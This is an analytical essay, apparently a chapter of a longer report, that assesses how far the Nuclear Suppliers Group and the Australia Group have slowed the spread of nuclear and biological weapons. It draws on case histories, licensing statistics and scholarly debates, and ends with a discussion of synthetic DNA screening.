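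American and British intelligence agencies exposed the network, with the help of informants inside it. In October 2003, authorities diverted a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to an Italian port and found Malaysian-made centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already talking to the United States and Britain about giving up its weapons programmes, and announced in December that it would. The equipment and documents it handed over led back to Pakistan. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him.

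Pakistani officials have blamed the sales on Khan and other rogue individuals. Specialists doubt this, according to Gheorghe (2019), because the Pakistani government had itself shown an interest in exporting centrifuges. Her paper, *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, makes the most ambitious case for the effect of supplier regimes. It treats the episode as an exception that counts in favour of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since Iran and North Korea could get sensitive technology only from a supplier outside the group. Gheorghe adds that Pakistan's enrichment technology enabled North Korea to become a nuclear weapons state. This overstates Pakistan's role, because North Korea made its first bomb, tested in 2006, with plutonium from its own reactor.

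The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 by adopting Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to control exports that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all control to its guidelines the same year. Resolution 1540 legally required Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where Dubai is, to oversee workshops and traders like those Khan had used, though states still needed officials to run the controls.

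### An exception for India

In 2005, the United States agreed to seek civil nuclear trade with India, which it wanted as a partner in Asia. India had refused to sign the NPT, had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and would not accept full-scope safeguards. The trade therefore needed an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule requiring those safeguards. The group works by consensus, so every member had to agree.

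The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its safeguards rule in September 2008, after several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, had held out against heavy American lobbying. India promised to separate its civil reactors from its military ones, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, sign an additional protocol and continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. In return, members could sell it reactors and fuel. India kept eight power reactors outside safeguards.

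Supporters of the exemption argued that it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection than continued isolation would, and that India, unlike Pakistan, had not sold enrichment technology to others. Critics replied that India was short of uranium, and that importing fuel for its civil reactors would let it use more of its own uranium for weapons. Both arguments are correct but incomplete. The greater harm was to the rule, which had spared suppliers from having to agree on a buyer's intentions. After 2008, members also had to agree on which states deserved an exception, and their positions depended on which states they were friendly with.

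After joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, China sold further reactors to its partner Pakistan, saying that an agreement made before it joined covered them. Gheorghe describes these sales as undermining one of the group's key rules. India wants to join the group, with American and Russian support. China opposes this and favours admitting Pakistan, which few others want.

### The criteria of 2011

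Members did manage to tighten the rules on enrichment and reprocessing. At their meeting in June 2011, they replaced the general promise of restraint with a list of conditions for a buyer:

- It belongs to the NPT and complies with it fully.
- The IAEA has not found it in serious breach of its safeguards obligations.
- It has full-scope safeguards and an additional protocol in force, or, until it has the protocol, takes part in an approved regional inspection arrangement.
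- It applies export controls of its own and has promised the supplier not to use the technology for explosives.

The regional arrangement was a concession to Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's plants and had not accepted the additional protocol. Suppliers should also, as far as possible, deliver enrichment equipment as a "black box", so that the buyer can run the machines but not learn how to copy them. Despite its exemption, India does not qualify because it is not in the NPT.

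The criteria mostly confirmed the members' existing practice of not selling this technology to countries without it. A written standard matters more when a member is tempted to make an exception, as one may be for Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia obtained a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 and has since been using competition among larger suppliers to seek power reactors and, it hopes, enrichment. Its crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible.

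The United States prefers that such a buyer agree to give up enrichment and reprocessing, terms known as the "gold standard". Russia offers to build, own and operate the plant, which leaves the buyer with little technology to divert. When Gheorghe wrote, China had not said whether it would insist on anything similar. A buyer with a lenient supplier available has less reason to accept strict terms. In November 2025, the United States and Saudi Arabia declared their negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation complete. Saudi Arabia had no additional protocol in force at the time, so it did not meet the group's criteria for receiving enrichment technology.

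### A group of rivals

The group has so far continued its routine work despite quarrels among its members. It issued a new version of its dual-use guidelines in 2023, more than a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, while Russia and the governments that had sanctioned it were still attending the same meetings. Members have had more trouble agreeing on whom to admit. The group has had 48 members since Serbia joined in 2013, and India, which applied in 2016, remains outside because any member can block its admission.

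American influence is also weaker than it was in 1992. Brennan (2025) argues in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* that the United States is losing its dominance in nuclear exports, and with it the ability to shape non-proliferation norms. In the 1970s, Washington could threaten to withhold reactors, fuel and finance. That threat is less effective against a buyer who can get all three from Russia or China.

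### Does competition among suppliers spread the bomb?

Gheorghe's theory would predict trouble from this. She divides the nuclear market into buyers, suppliers and "thwarters", the great powers that try to stop the spread of weapons. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can set them against each other to get a lower price, a better product and laxer conditions. The number of possible contests grows quickly with the number of suppliers. A buyer with ten suppliers who invites bids from four at a time can choose among 10!/(4!·6!), or 210, groups of bidders. The great powers can end this by organising suppliers into a cartel that refuses to sell certain things to anyone new. But they have to cooperate, and they are less likely to succeed when there are more of them and their rivalry is fiercer.

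To test this, Gheorghe recorded who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She then compared this trade with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons.

| Period | Great powers, in Gheorghe's account | New nuclear weapons states | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 4.3 years |
| 1975–90 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 8 years |
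| 1991–2014 | One, the United States | 1 | 24 years |

South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period, so the total did not rise. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants also fell sharply after 1975.

Ten cases are very few. If ten states had acquired the bomb at random moments over those 70 years, seven or more would have done so in the first 30 about 8% of the time. Still, something probably did slow the bomb's spread, because the number of countries with enough industry to attempt one kept growing, and one would have expected new nuclear states to appear faster in the later periods.

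It is less clear that the cartel caused the decline. The seven early cases include the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe leaves off her own list of states that the nuclear market helped. Without them, the count across her three periods is five, two and one, a less steep fall. A bigger problem is that she calls the Nuclear Suppliers Group "highly effective" from 1975, although for most of the years to 1990 it did not meet, had no dual-use list and did not require full-scope safeguards. She also writes that members agreed in the early 1990s to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, but Stewart found that they could agree only on restraint.

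Her trade figures also count only complete facilities. Pakistan and Iraq bought components, as one would expect once nobody was offering whole plants, so a record of plant sales would show a shrinking market even while their agents were buying parts across Europe. The figures support the claim that suppliers stopped selling plants, but they cannot show that buyers stopped getting what they needed.

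#### India, South Korea and Romania

Gheorghe's case studies are better evidence than her count because they follow individual governments as they shopped for nuclear technology. India, her example of an open market, was very good at this. Homi Bhabha, the head of its nuclear programme, went to Moscow in July 1955, just as the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny a deal with the Soviets. India also let Britain know about its talks with France. Britain then supplied a better research reactor design than France's and left India more control over the reactor. American firms built India's first nuclear power stations and helped with its first reprocessing plant, and by 1964 India was producing plutonium.

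South Korea began seeking a nuclear option in 1969, after President Nixon told America's Asian allies to do more for their own defence. It approached Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. American intelligence thought South Korea could have a weapon within ten years. The United States at first offered it a share in a multinational reprocessing centre, but saw that Seoul would use the offer to bargain with the French. It put pressure on the suppliers instead. France agreed to withdraw if it was compensated. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and Washington threatened to cut off funding for the ones it had already sold. Seoul began to back down in January 1976. Its scientists later experimented with enrichment in a laboratory, but realised they could not make enough material for a bomb there, and by 1981 the government had given up.

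This case comes about as close to prevention as any on record. South Korea wanted the capability and had found a seller, but did not get it because the sellers refused. However, the suppliers' guidelines were only two months old when Seoul started to yield, and most of the pressure came from the United States, which defended South Korea and financed its reactors. A government that did not depend on Washington would have had less reason to give in.

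Romania is the weakest of the three cases. It too was good at playing suppliers against each other. When the director general of Canada's state reactor company saw the terms his side was preparing to offer, he asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract for five reactors. In 1978, Romania bought hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can extract plutonium from spent fuel, from a French firm that offered a lower price and less intrusive inspections than the American alternative. France had been party to the guidelines for more than two years by then. Romanian scientists used the cells to extract plutonium in 1985. Gheorghe attributes the end of the programme in the early 1990s to the stronger suppliers' group, which left Romania unable to find the foreign help it needed. But Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator who had wanted the option, had fallen in December 1989, and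 it is unclear how much his successors still wanted what the suppliers would have refused them.

Gheorghe's book on the same theory, *Market of Doom*, adds other cases. According to its blurb, latecomers such as Brazil and Iraq "ran into a coordinated wall of supplier discipline". This seems wrong for Iraq in the 1980s, which had German experts, nearly complete drawings of an advanced centrifuge and a share in one of its own suppliers.

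#### Early's alternative

In *Article Review 136*, Early (2020) accepts that great-power politics affected what buyers could get, but thinks simpler explanations fit the same trend. One is that treaties, norms and export controls, such as the NPT, nuclear-weapon-free zones and Resolution 1540, accumulated over the decades and would have reduced the number of aspiring nuclear states whatever the great powers did. Another is that suppliers did not fully understand in the 1950s which technologies were dangerous to share, and learned this from India's 1974 test. If they did, they are unlikely ever to be as generous again.

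Both accounts make the same predictions about the past, so only future evidence could distinguish them. Gheorghe dates the end of American dominance to about 2014 and expects proliferation to rise sharply as several powers compete. Early's account implies that most of the restraint should last, and he suggested waiting 10 to 20 years for the answer. By the end of 2025, no state had acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea, which slightly favours Early, though Saudi Arabia's search for enrichment technology is what Gheorghe's theory predicts.

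### Could buyers do without the suppliers?

Gheorghe and Early disagree about why suppliers became stricter, but both assume that strictness matters. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that it mostly does not matter for the basic gas centrifuge. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials. His evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and studies that the American and British governments had kept secret.

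The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak. But by the 1960s, Kemp writes in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians" could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit into a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014, such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. If each centrifuge manages 1 SWU a year, one bomb a year takes about 4,800 of them, or roughly $4,000 per machine, including the building and pipework. Kemp's point is that a plant can be built at that price only if the parts are simple enough for an ordinary workshop to make in quantity.

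He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He found that technology had once been a barrier, but that the barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s as machine tools improved and the centrifuge stayed the same. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that, by his count, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment that many of today's developing countries could match. LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary on his article, adds that the necessary information has long been public and that a small secret plant is unlikely to be detected from a distance.

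American officials had worried about this early on. In 1960, according to the National Security Archive, staff at the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended keeping centrifuge work secret. They expected secrecy to protect only the latest advances, so they also wanted safeguards on centrifuge exports and controls on the uranium trade. A study by the Union Carbide Nuclear Company found that even a country with as little industry as Cuba could have centrifuges within eight years if a larger nation helped it. Kemp argues that the spread of ordinary manufacturing has since removed the need for such help.

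If he is right, the suppliers' dual-use list came late, because they agreed on it in 1992, just after the technical barrier disappeared.

Yet the governments that most wanted centrifuges did not behave as if they could easily make them. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all went abroad for designs and parts, at considerable expense and risk of discovery. Iraq made little progress until German experts arrived. Libya ordered a complete plant and still never enriched uranium in any useful amount. Kemp's explanation for these failures is that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. He accepts that export controls make such weaknesses worse and help to keep better centrifuges, and other routes to the bomb, out of reach. He does not want to abolish them.

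This concession is important because a supplier regime can matter a good deal for the few countries most eager to have a centrifuge, even if it is irrelevant to most of the countries able to build one. The countries that managed without help include Italy and Sweden, which had good engineers and never built a bomb. A government like Libya's wanted a bomb but lacked the engineers to build centrifuges on its own.

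### What delay is worth

Evidence of delay is easier to find than evidence of prevention. In *Preventing Black-Market Trade in Nuclear Technology*, Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2018) study how states buy what they need for weapons programmes. They conclude that blocking illicit purchases has sometimes slowed these programmes and raised their cost, but do not claim that it can stop illicit trade altogether. Blocking purchases is useful because it gives diplomacy more time.

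Comparing Pakistan with Iran gives some idea of how long export controls can delay a programme. Khan brought his designs home in 1975, when hardly anyone controlled centrifuge components, and Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Iran bought drawings of an early Pakistani centrifuge in 1987 and, by its own later admission to the IAEA, first tested one with uranium gas in 1999. Iran took twelve years where Pakistan took three, and the dual-use list came into force during those twelve years. Much of the difference must have other causes. Iran was at war until 1988, it did not always give the programme priority, and it had bought its knowledge from Khan, whereas Pakistan had Khan himself. Even if export controls account for only a few of the nine extra years, that delay was useful, because the outside world learned of Iran's enrichment plant in 2002, before it was running.

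The delay caused by supplier controls can also shrink over time. In 2013, a researcher told MIT News that North Korea's programme, which had once relied heavily on foreign technology, seemed to be growing more independent of it. A state that cannot buy a part has a reason to learn to make it, and once it can, refusing to sell it the part no longer delays its programme.

Delaying a weapons program helps only if something happens in the meantime to stop it. In Libya, sanctions and years of negotiation had given the government reasons to change course before its centrifuges were ready, whereas North Korea used the time to build bombs.

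### The states that did not want a bomb

Most countries never tried to get around the suppliers' controls. Kemp told MIT News that most of those able to build nuclear weapons have not done so, because they were content to have the capability or unwilling to give up good relations with the United States and its partners. Membership of the NPT and the general disapproval of nuclear weapons probably strengthened that preference. Sokolski (2010), in *Nuclear Power, Energy Markets, and Proliferation*, argues that market economics, more than any other force, has kept most states from having large civil nuclear programmes, which can bring a state well on the way to a weapon.

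Gheorghe's own figures suggest that falling demand accounts for part of the trend. She counts 24 states that had sought nuclear weapons, or the ability to build them quickly, at some time by 2014. Twelve were doing so in the late 1970s, but in 2014 she finds only Saudi Arabia still seeking that ability. Her theory explains why a state that wants the bomb fails to get it, and she says that a cartel does not necessarily stop states from wanting it. Some governments may have given up because they saw that nobody would sell to them, as South Korea did. Others changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with suppliers. South Africa, for example, already had its weapons when it decided to dismantle them.

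The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a smaller effect than its reputation suggests, but still a substantial one. Its best-supported achievement is that its members almost entirely stopped selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none. The United States pressed for this first, and the group made it a standard. Buyers then had to assemble plants from parts, which took longer, cost more and gave intelligence agencies orders and shipments to track. The effect was greatest on governments that badly wanted a weapon but could not make the equipment themselves, such as Iraq and Libya, and small where a country had capable engineers. In nearly all these cases, an ally, an inspector or the threat of sanctions also put pressure on the buyer.

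## 1972 to 2026: the Australia Group and controls on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month before the seven nuclear suppliers first met in London. It bans all parties from developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons, and so goes further than the NPT, which leaves five states with nuclear weapons. Parties may still keep dangerous microbes and toxins if the types and quantities have a peaceful justification, because vaccine makers and hospitals need them.

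Two articles of the Biological Weapons Convention deal with trade. Article III bars parties from transferring biological weapons to anyone or helping any state make or acquire them. Article X commits parties to facilitate, and gives them the right to take part in, "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. A fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes or cells, could fall under either article, depending on what the buyer does with it. The NPT made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards, which gave suppliers something definite to check. The biological convention sets no such condition, so an exporting government has to judge the buyer's purpose for itself.

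The convention also has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Negotiators tried to fill this gap in the 1990s. By 1998 they were discussing compulsory declarations, on-site inspections and a permanent international organisation, according to *Biological Agents and Associated Equipment and Technical Data*, a report from the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and could expose the secrets of its companies and its biodefence programme. A review conference in 2022 set up a working group to try again. In June 2026, the Australia Group (2026) was still encouraging that working group to make progress on compliance and verification.

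### From chemicals to biology

The Australia Group began with chemicals rather than biology. In early 1984, UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and that at least some of the ingredients had come through legitimate trade, according to the Australia Group's *History*. Several governments responded by controlling exports of certain chemicals, but their rules differed and buyers tried to get around them. Australia proposed that these governments meet to align their controls. Fifteen countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. Their first common list had five chemicals, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

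Accounts disagree about when the group added biology. NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* dates the first steps to 1990, whereas Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, gives 1991. The change happened in stages, which the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency sets out meeting by meeting:

| Meeting | What the members did about biology |
|---|---|
| December 1989 | Put biological weapons on the agenda for the first time |
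| June 1990 | Adopted guidelines |
| December 1991 | Agreed the first export controls, on microbes, toxins and one item of equipment |
| June 1992 | Agreed a list of human, animal and plant pathogens |
| June 1993 | Completed the controls on agents and equipment, and adopted the no-undercut rule |

The group says it acted because dual-use materials were being diverted to biological weapons programmes. Members had adopted their guidelines before Iraq invaded Kuwait, so the discovery of Iraq's weapons programmes in 1991 cannot have been the original reason. The discovery may have sped up their work, as it did for the nuclear suppliers, who agreed their own dual-use list in April 1992. In October 1995, members revised the lists again after learning more about what Iraq had done.

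### What the lists cover

The first biological list, published in 1992, had 61 entries, made up of 18 bacteria, four rickettsiae (also bacteria), 25 viruses and 14 toxins, according to IDSA (2008), an Indian defence institute. The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 103, made up of 22 bacteria, 57 viruses, 22 toxins and two fungi. The number of viruses has more than doubled, while the number of bacteria has not changed. Plant pathogens have a separate list.

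The controls on organisms apply to live cultures and to material deliberately contaminated with them. They do not apply to vaccines, and some toxins are exempt in the form of approved medicines. Members also keep a short warning list of organisms, including one that the group describes as ubiquitous but that past weapons programmes have acquired. Nuclear suppliers do not have this problem with highly enriched uranium, because it does not occur in nature.

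The current equipment list has eleven categories, most of them ordinary in the drug or food industry. Fermenters, for example, need a licence under the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) if their total internal volume is 20 litres or more and they meet a containment requirement. Members lowered the threshold from 100 litres in 2002, when governments were newly worried about terrorists. They also ask companies to look out for unusual orders of smaller vessels. A lower threshold catches more suspicious sales, but it also brings more university laboratories and small drug companies into the licensing system, and officials must pick out the suspicious buyers among them.

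The controls extend to technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, make or use a listed item. This includes training and consulting, so a company may need a licence to teach a skill as well as to ship a machine. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt, which leaves much biological knowledge outside the controls. The exemption is hard to avoid because biologists publish most of what they learn.

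#### Unlisted goods

Under the Australia Group's catch-all control, an exporter who knows that unlisted goods are meant for a weapons programme must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

American law goes further. In 1998, exporters needed a licence if they knew their goods would go to a biological weapons programme in certain specified countries, and officials could also impose the requirement case by case for any destination. By 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biological Agents and Associated Equipment and Technology* (2007), the knowledge-based requirement applied to every country, including other members of the Australia Group. Americans also could not knowingly finance such a sale or arrange its freight.

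The no-undercut rule does not cover unlisted goods, even though the lists offer members little help in those cases. The Australia Group exempts refusals under a catch-all control from the duty to consult, and only encourages members to share information about them. Governments base these refusals on intelligence about a particular buyer, which they may not want to share with forty other members.

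### Few refusals

Members approve nearly all the applications they receive. In fiscal year 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration received 509 applications to export biological agents, worth $85 million. It approved 484, refused two and returned 17 without a decision. In 2006, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved 1,363 applications for agents and equipment and refused two, which covered goods worth a total of $1,232.

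Officials also returned 81 applications in 2006, mostly because the applicants had given too little information about the deal. Some exporters may have dropped a doubtful sale at that point, so the number of refusals may understate how many sales licensing stopped. Still, refusals of biological exports look unusually rare. For dual-use goods of all kinds, EU member states reported 487 refusals and 18,549 individual licences in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). That is one refusal for every 38 licences, compared with one for every 680 or so in the American figures for 2006. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different governments and decades, and the European ones cover everything from nuclear equipment to encryption.

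The penalties that American officials imposed in those years were for breaking export rules, not for arming foreign governments with biological weapons. In 2006, Thomas Butler, a Texas doctor, agreed to pay $37,400 and lose his export privileges for ten years to settle charges that he had sent 30 vials of plague bacteria to Tanzania without a licence. The year before, officials fined the medical supplier Becton Dickinson $123,000 after it and its Singapore subsidiary exported life-science products to Indian nuclear and defence bodies on an American blacklist. These cases suggest that officials were enforcing the rules, but they are not evidence that the rules stopped a weapon.

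The American government claimed little more than this. In its 1998 assessment, the Bureau of Export Administration judged the controls likely to achieve their purpose even though other countries sold the same items. It said the controls affirmed American opposition to biological weapons and served to "distance the United States from such activities", aims a government can achieve even if the buyer gets the goods elsewhere.

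### After the sale

Suppose a supplier sells a power reactor and a vaccine plant to the same country. IAEA inspectors will visit the reactor for as long as it runs, count its fuel and check the count against the operator's records. If fuel goes missing, the supplier and everyone else will probably hear about it.

No international inspector will visit the vaccine plant. The supplier's government has the buyer's written assurances and can send an official to check that the fermenters are still there. But the buyer can misuse a fermenter without moving it, so an official who finds it in place learns little about what it has been used to grow.

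The chemical side of the Australia Group's work has been closer to the nuclear model since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The group's work on biological weapons has no equivalent inspectorate to support it. The OPCW's efforts to establish the full extent of Syria's chemical weapons programme entered a new phase after the Assad government fell in December 2024, and in May 2026 it reported a significant find of undeclared munitions and chemicals.

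### Iraq: buying openly

Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War. In the second half of the 1980s, Western suppliers sold it much of what its biological programme needed, mostly legally. One seller was the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit that supplies microbes to researchers. A US Senate committee reported in 1994 that the collection had shipped cultures to Iraq under Commerce Department licences. Some of the recipients were universities and ministries. European companies sold Iraq laboratory equipment and large amounts of the nutrients used to grow microbes.

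Switzerland did refuse to license an Iraqi order for large fermenters, but Iraq instead moved equipment to its weapons plant from civilian facilities it already owned. The refusal may have caused Iraq some delay and inconvenience.

The Australia Group had no biological controls when Iraq made its purchases, so the purchases were not a failure of those controls. Today any member would require a licence to export the cultures and the larger fermenters. But American officials did license the cultures, after reviewing the orders from universities and ministries and finding nothing wrong. A common list would have made other governments review such orders too, but it would not have given them any better way to tell what the Iraqis wanted the cultures for.

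Trade records eventually helped expose the programme. In 1995, UN inspectors used information from suppliers to show that Iraq had imported far more nutrients than its hospitals could have used. That July, Iraq admitted making biological agents for use as weapons. In August, after the former head of its arms industries defected, it admitted putting them into bombs and missiles. The inspectors could press the question only because the Security Council had sent them into a defeated country, since the convention itself gave nobody the authority to ask.

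### The Soviet Union: a domestic supply

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then expanded its own weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines. The programme relied mainly on Soviet culture collections, factories and research institutes, but it also bought some Western equipment. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who gave Western governments their first detailed account of Biopreparat, defected in 1989 while visiting an equipment maker in France. However, a country with its own microbiology industry could have managed without such purchases.

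The Australia Group adopted its first biological export controls in December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved. Earlier controls would probably have made little difference to the Soviet biological weapons programme, because supplier regimes are useful against states that need to buy, and the Soviet Union needed to buy very little. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no effect on the Soviet nuclear arsenal either, so it would be unfair to count the Soviet Union against one regime and not the other.

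The case is more damaging to the convention, which had banned the programme but gave other parties no way to check compliance. In 1992, President Yeltsin acknowledged that the work had continued. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to exchange data and visit each other's sites. The visits stopped within a few years and never included Russia's military laboratories.

### Aum Shinrikyo: inside a member state

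Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It had also tried to make biological weapons. In the first half of the 1990s, its members released the resulting material several times in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died as a result.

Japan had belonged to the Australia Group since 1985, but this made little difference to Aum. Export licences apply only to goods that cross a border, and Aum was based in Japan and bought most of its supplies there. It had plenty of money, companies to order through and members with scientific training.

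The Australia Group's controls had little to do with the failure of Aum's biological work. Aum's lack of skill seems to have mattered more than any shortage of equipment. In October 1995, the attacks led the Australia Group's members to discuss chemical and biological terrorism at their meeting, a threat the group's rules had not been written to address. Preventing terrorists from acquiring such weapons later became one of the group's formal aims.

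The next serious attack, in 2001, also involved no export. Someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. Investigators traced the material to a US Army laboratory.

### Members and outsiders

The Australia Group has 42 member countries, of which 17 joined in 1985, according to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. It grew to 30 by 1996 and took in most of central and eastern Europe over the following decade. Since 2007, it has admitted only Mexico, in 2013, and India, in 2018.

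India's entry into the Australia Group was much easier than its attempt to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group expects applicants to belong to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, to produce, export or tranship listed goods, and to have working export controls. India belongs to both conventions, so it needed no exemption. China, which has blocked India from joining the nuclear group, has no vote in the Australia Group.

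Russia is also outside the Australia Group, which Brockmann points out is the only one of the four main export control regimes without Russia as a member. The group's members have therefore avoided the arguments over Ukraine that have slowed the other three, and they have agreed on changes to their lists more consistently. Australia permanently chairs the group and provides the secretariat, so the group doesn't have to look for a new volunteer every year. Brockmann finds that, even with these advantages, the group has made no major reform in ten years.

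The Australia Group's members get on well partly because many important producers are absent. The nuclear suppliers' group included both superpowers from its first meeting. In the late 1990s, the Bureau of Export Administration listed 20 places outside the Australia Group, including China, Russia, Brazil, Israel and Singapore, where its reviews had found controlled microbes or equipment available. Only four of them (Bulgaria, Ukraine, Mexico and India) have joined since. By 2007, the U.S. Department of Commerce was saying that most of the controlled agents and equipment were available from many sources.

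Many governments outside the Australia Group have copied its lists, or have adopted the EU's list, which includes them. China has had its own export regulations for dual-use biological goods since 2002, with a list much like the group's. But a country that copies the lists does not receive the notices of refusals or have to consult anyone before making a sale.

Since 2014, non-members have also been able to declare that they will follow the guidelines. Only Kazakhstan had done so by early 2025, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group had six such adherents. Albania and Montenegro made the same declaration later that year, but none of the three is a major biotechnology producer. Brockmann suggests that some governments see adherence as second-class membership, with benefits that the group has never clearly spelled out. Full members get more benefits. In December 2023, for example, BIS (2023) relaxed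 American licensing requirements for exporting certain pathogens and toxins to them.

Changes to the lists also take time to become law. Members changed some of their biological controls in November 2021 and March 2022, and the United States added the changes to its regulations in January 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The EU's November 2024 update implemented decisions the regimes had made in 2023. In the meantime, exporters in different member countries worked from different lists.

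Some governments have begun to act on their own. In January 2025, the United States introduced controls on certain advanced laboratory equipment, citing national security and foreign policy. Officials cleared a final version that December, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves BIS Bio-Lab Equipment Final Rule* (2025). Brockmann worries that such national measures will draw staff and political attention away from the Australia Group and weaken its position as the standard-setting body.

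### The charge of discrimination

Developing countries have objected to the Australia Group for most of its existence. Their legal argument is that Article X of the convention gives states that have renounced biological weapons a right to trade in biology for peaceful purposes, and that a self-selected club of mostly rich countries should not decide which of the treaty's parties may exercise that right. The group also deliberates in secret, and its rules affect countries that had no part in writing them. According to The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, many developing countries came to see its work during the 1990s and 2000s as incompatible with the aims of the biological and chemical treaties.

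The members reply that Article III obliges them to avoid helping a weapons programme, which they can hardly do without looking at what they export. They state in their guidelines that they do not intend to impede trade that could not contribute to such a programme. The refusal figures support them on this point, since a country that turned down two biological exports in a year was not seriously restricting anyone's access to technology. The figures leave out buyers who never applied because they expected trouble, but there would have to be a great many of them to change this conclusion.

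The stronger part of the case is the complaint about who decides, which the low refusal rate does not address. The nuclear regime faces the same complaint, but the NPT divides its parties into states with nuclear weapons and states without. The biological convention treats all its parties alike, so a distinction between trusted members and suspect outsiders has less basis in the treaty. Brockmann describes the group as a major point of contention in the negotiations over inspections that collapsed in 2001. The exporters' controls had to do more because there were no inspectors, yet they made it harder to agree on inspections.

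#### Resolution 1540

Resolution 1540, which followed the exposure of Khan's nuclear network in 2004, weakened the objection for a time. It required every state to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on biological and chemical goods as well as nuclear ones, whether or not the state approved of the Australia Group. Governments that had no controls needed a list of goods to control, and the group's was free and ready to use.

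The resolution does not define "appropriate" controls. A Security Council committee collects reports from governments, but it has no inspectors and cannot punish a state that fails to enforce its controls. Few of the states that adopted controls later joined the Australia Group.

The argument returned in 2021, when the UN General Assembly adopted the first of three Chinese resolutions on the peaceful use of technology. The others followed in 2022 and 2024. Many governments read them as an attack on all the export control regimes. No Australia Group member voted for any of them, and India abstained each time. Kazakhstan, then the group's only adherent, voted for all three. In Brockmann's view, the resolutions attracted support because developing countries had accumulated many grievances, including some about sanctions unrelated to the regimes. The rivalry between China and the United States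 also played a part.

### Synthetic DNA

When the group drew up its first lists, people usually got a microbe from someone who already had it. Companies now make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends, and researchers use their products every day. According to NTI, members agreed in 2007 to pay particular attention to synthetic biological agents, and in 2008 they set up an advisory body on synthetic biology.

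The pathogen list now applies to an organism whether it is natural, modified or made from scratch. It also covers pieces of genetic material that code for listed toxins or for specified features of listed organisms, explicitly including chemically synthesised ones. The equipment list includes automated machines that make DNA above a set length, along with some of the software that runs them. In 2024, the United States also began controlling instruments that make peptides, the short chains from which proteins are built, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Chemicals and Biological Agents Updated*.

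An exporter can apply for a licence only if it knows that what it is sending is on the list. It can usually identify a bottled culture from the label, but a DNA company receives a string of letters and has to work out what it codes for. The company screens each order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking that the customer is a legitimate user. Export controls on synthetic DNA therefore rely on screening, which is not part of the Australia Group's rules and which companies first developed largely on their own.

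A group of leading DNA synthesis companies agreed on a common standard for screening orders in 2009, and the US government issued guidance the following year. Both were voluntary, as was the guidance Britain published in October 2024. Governments have been reluctant to go further because screening costs money and causes delays that customers dislike, so a country that requires it may put its own companies at a disadvantage.

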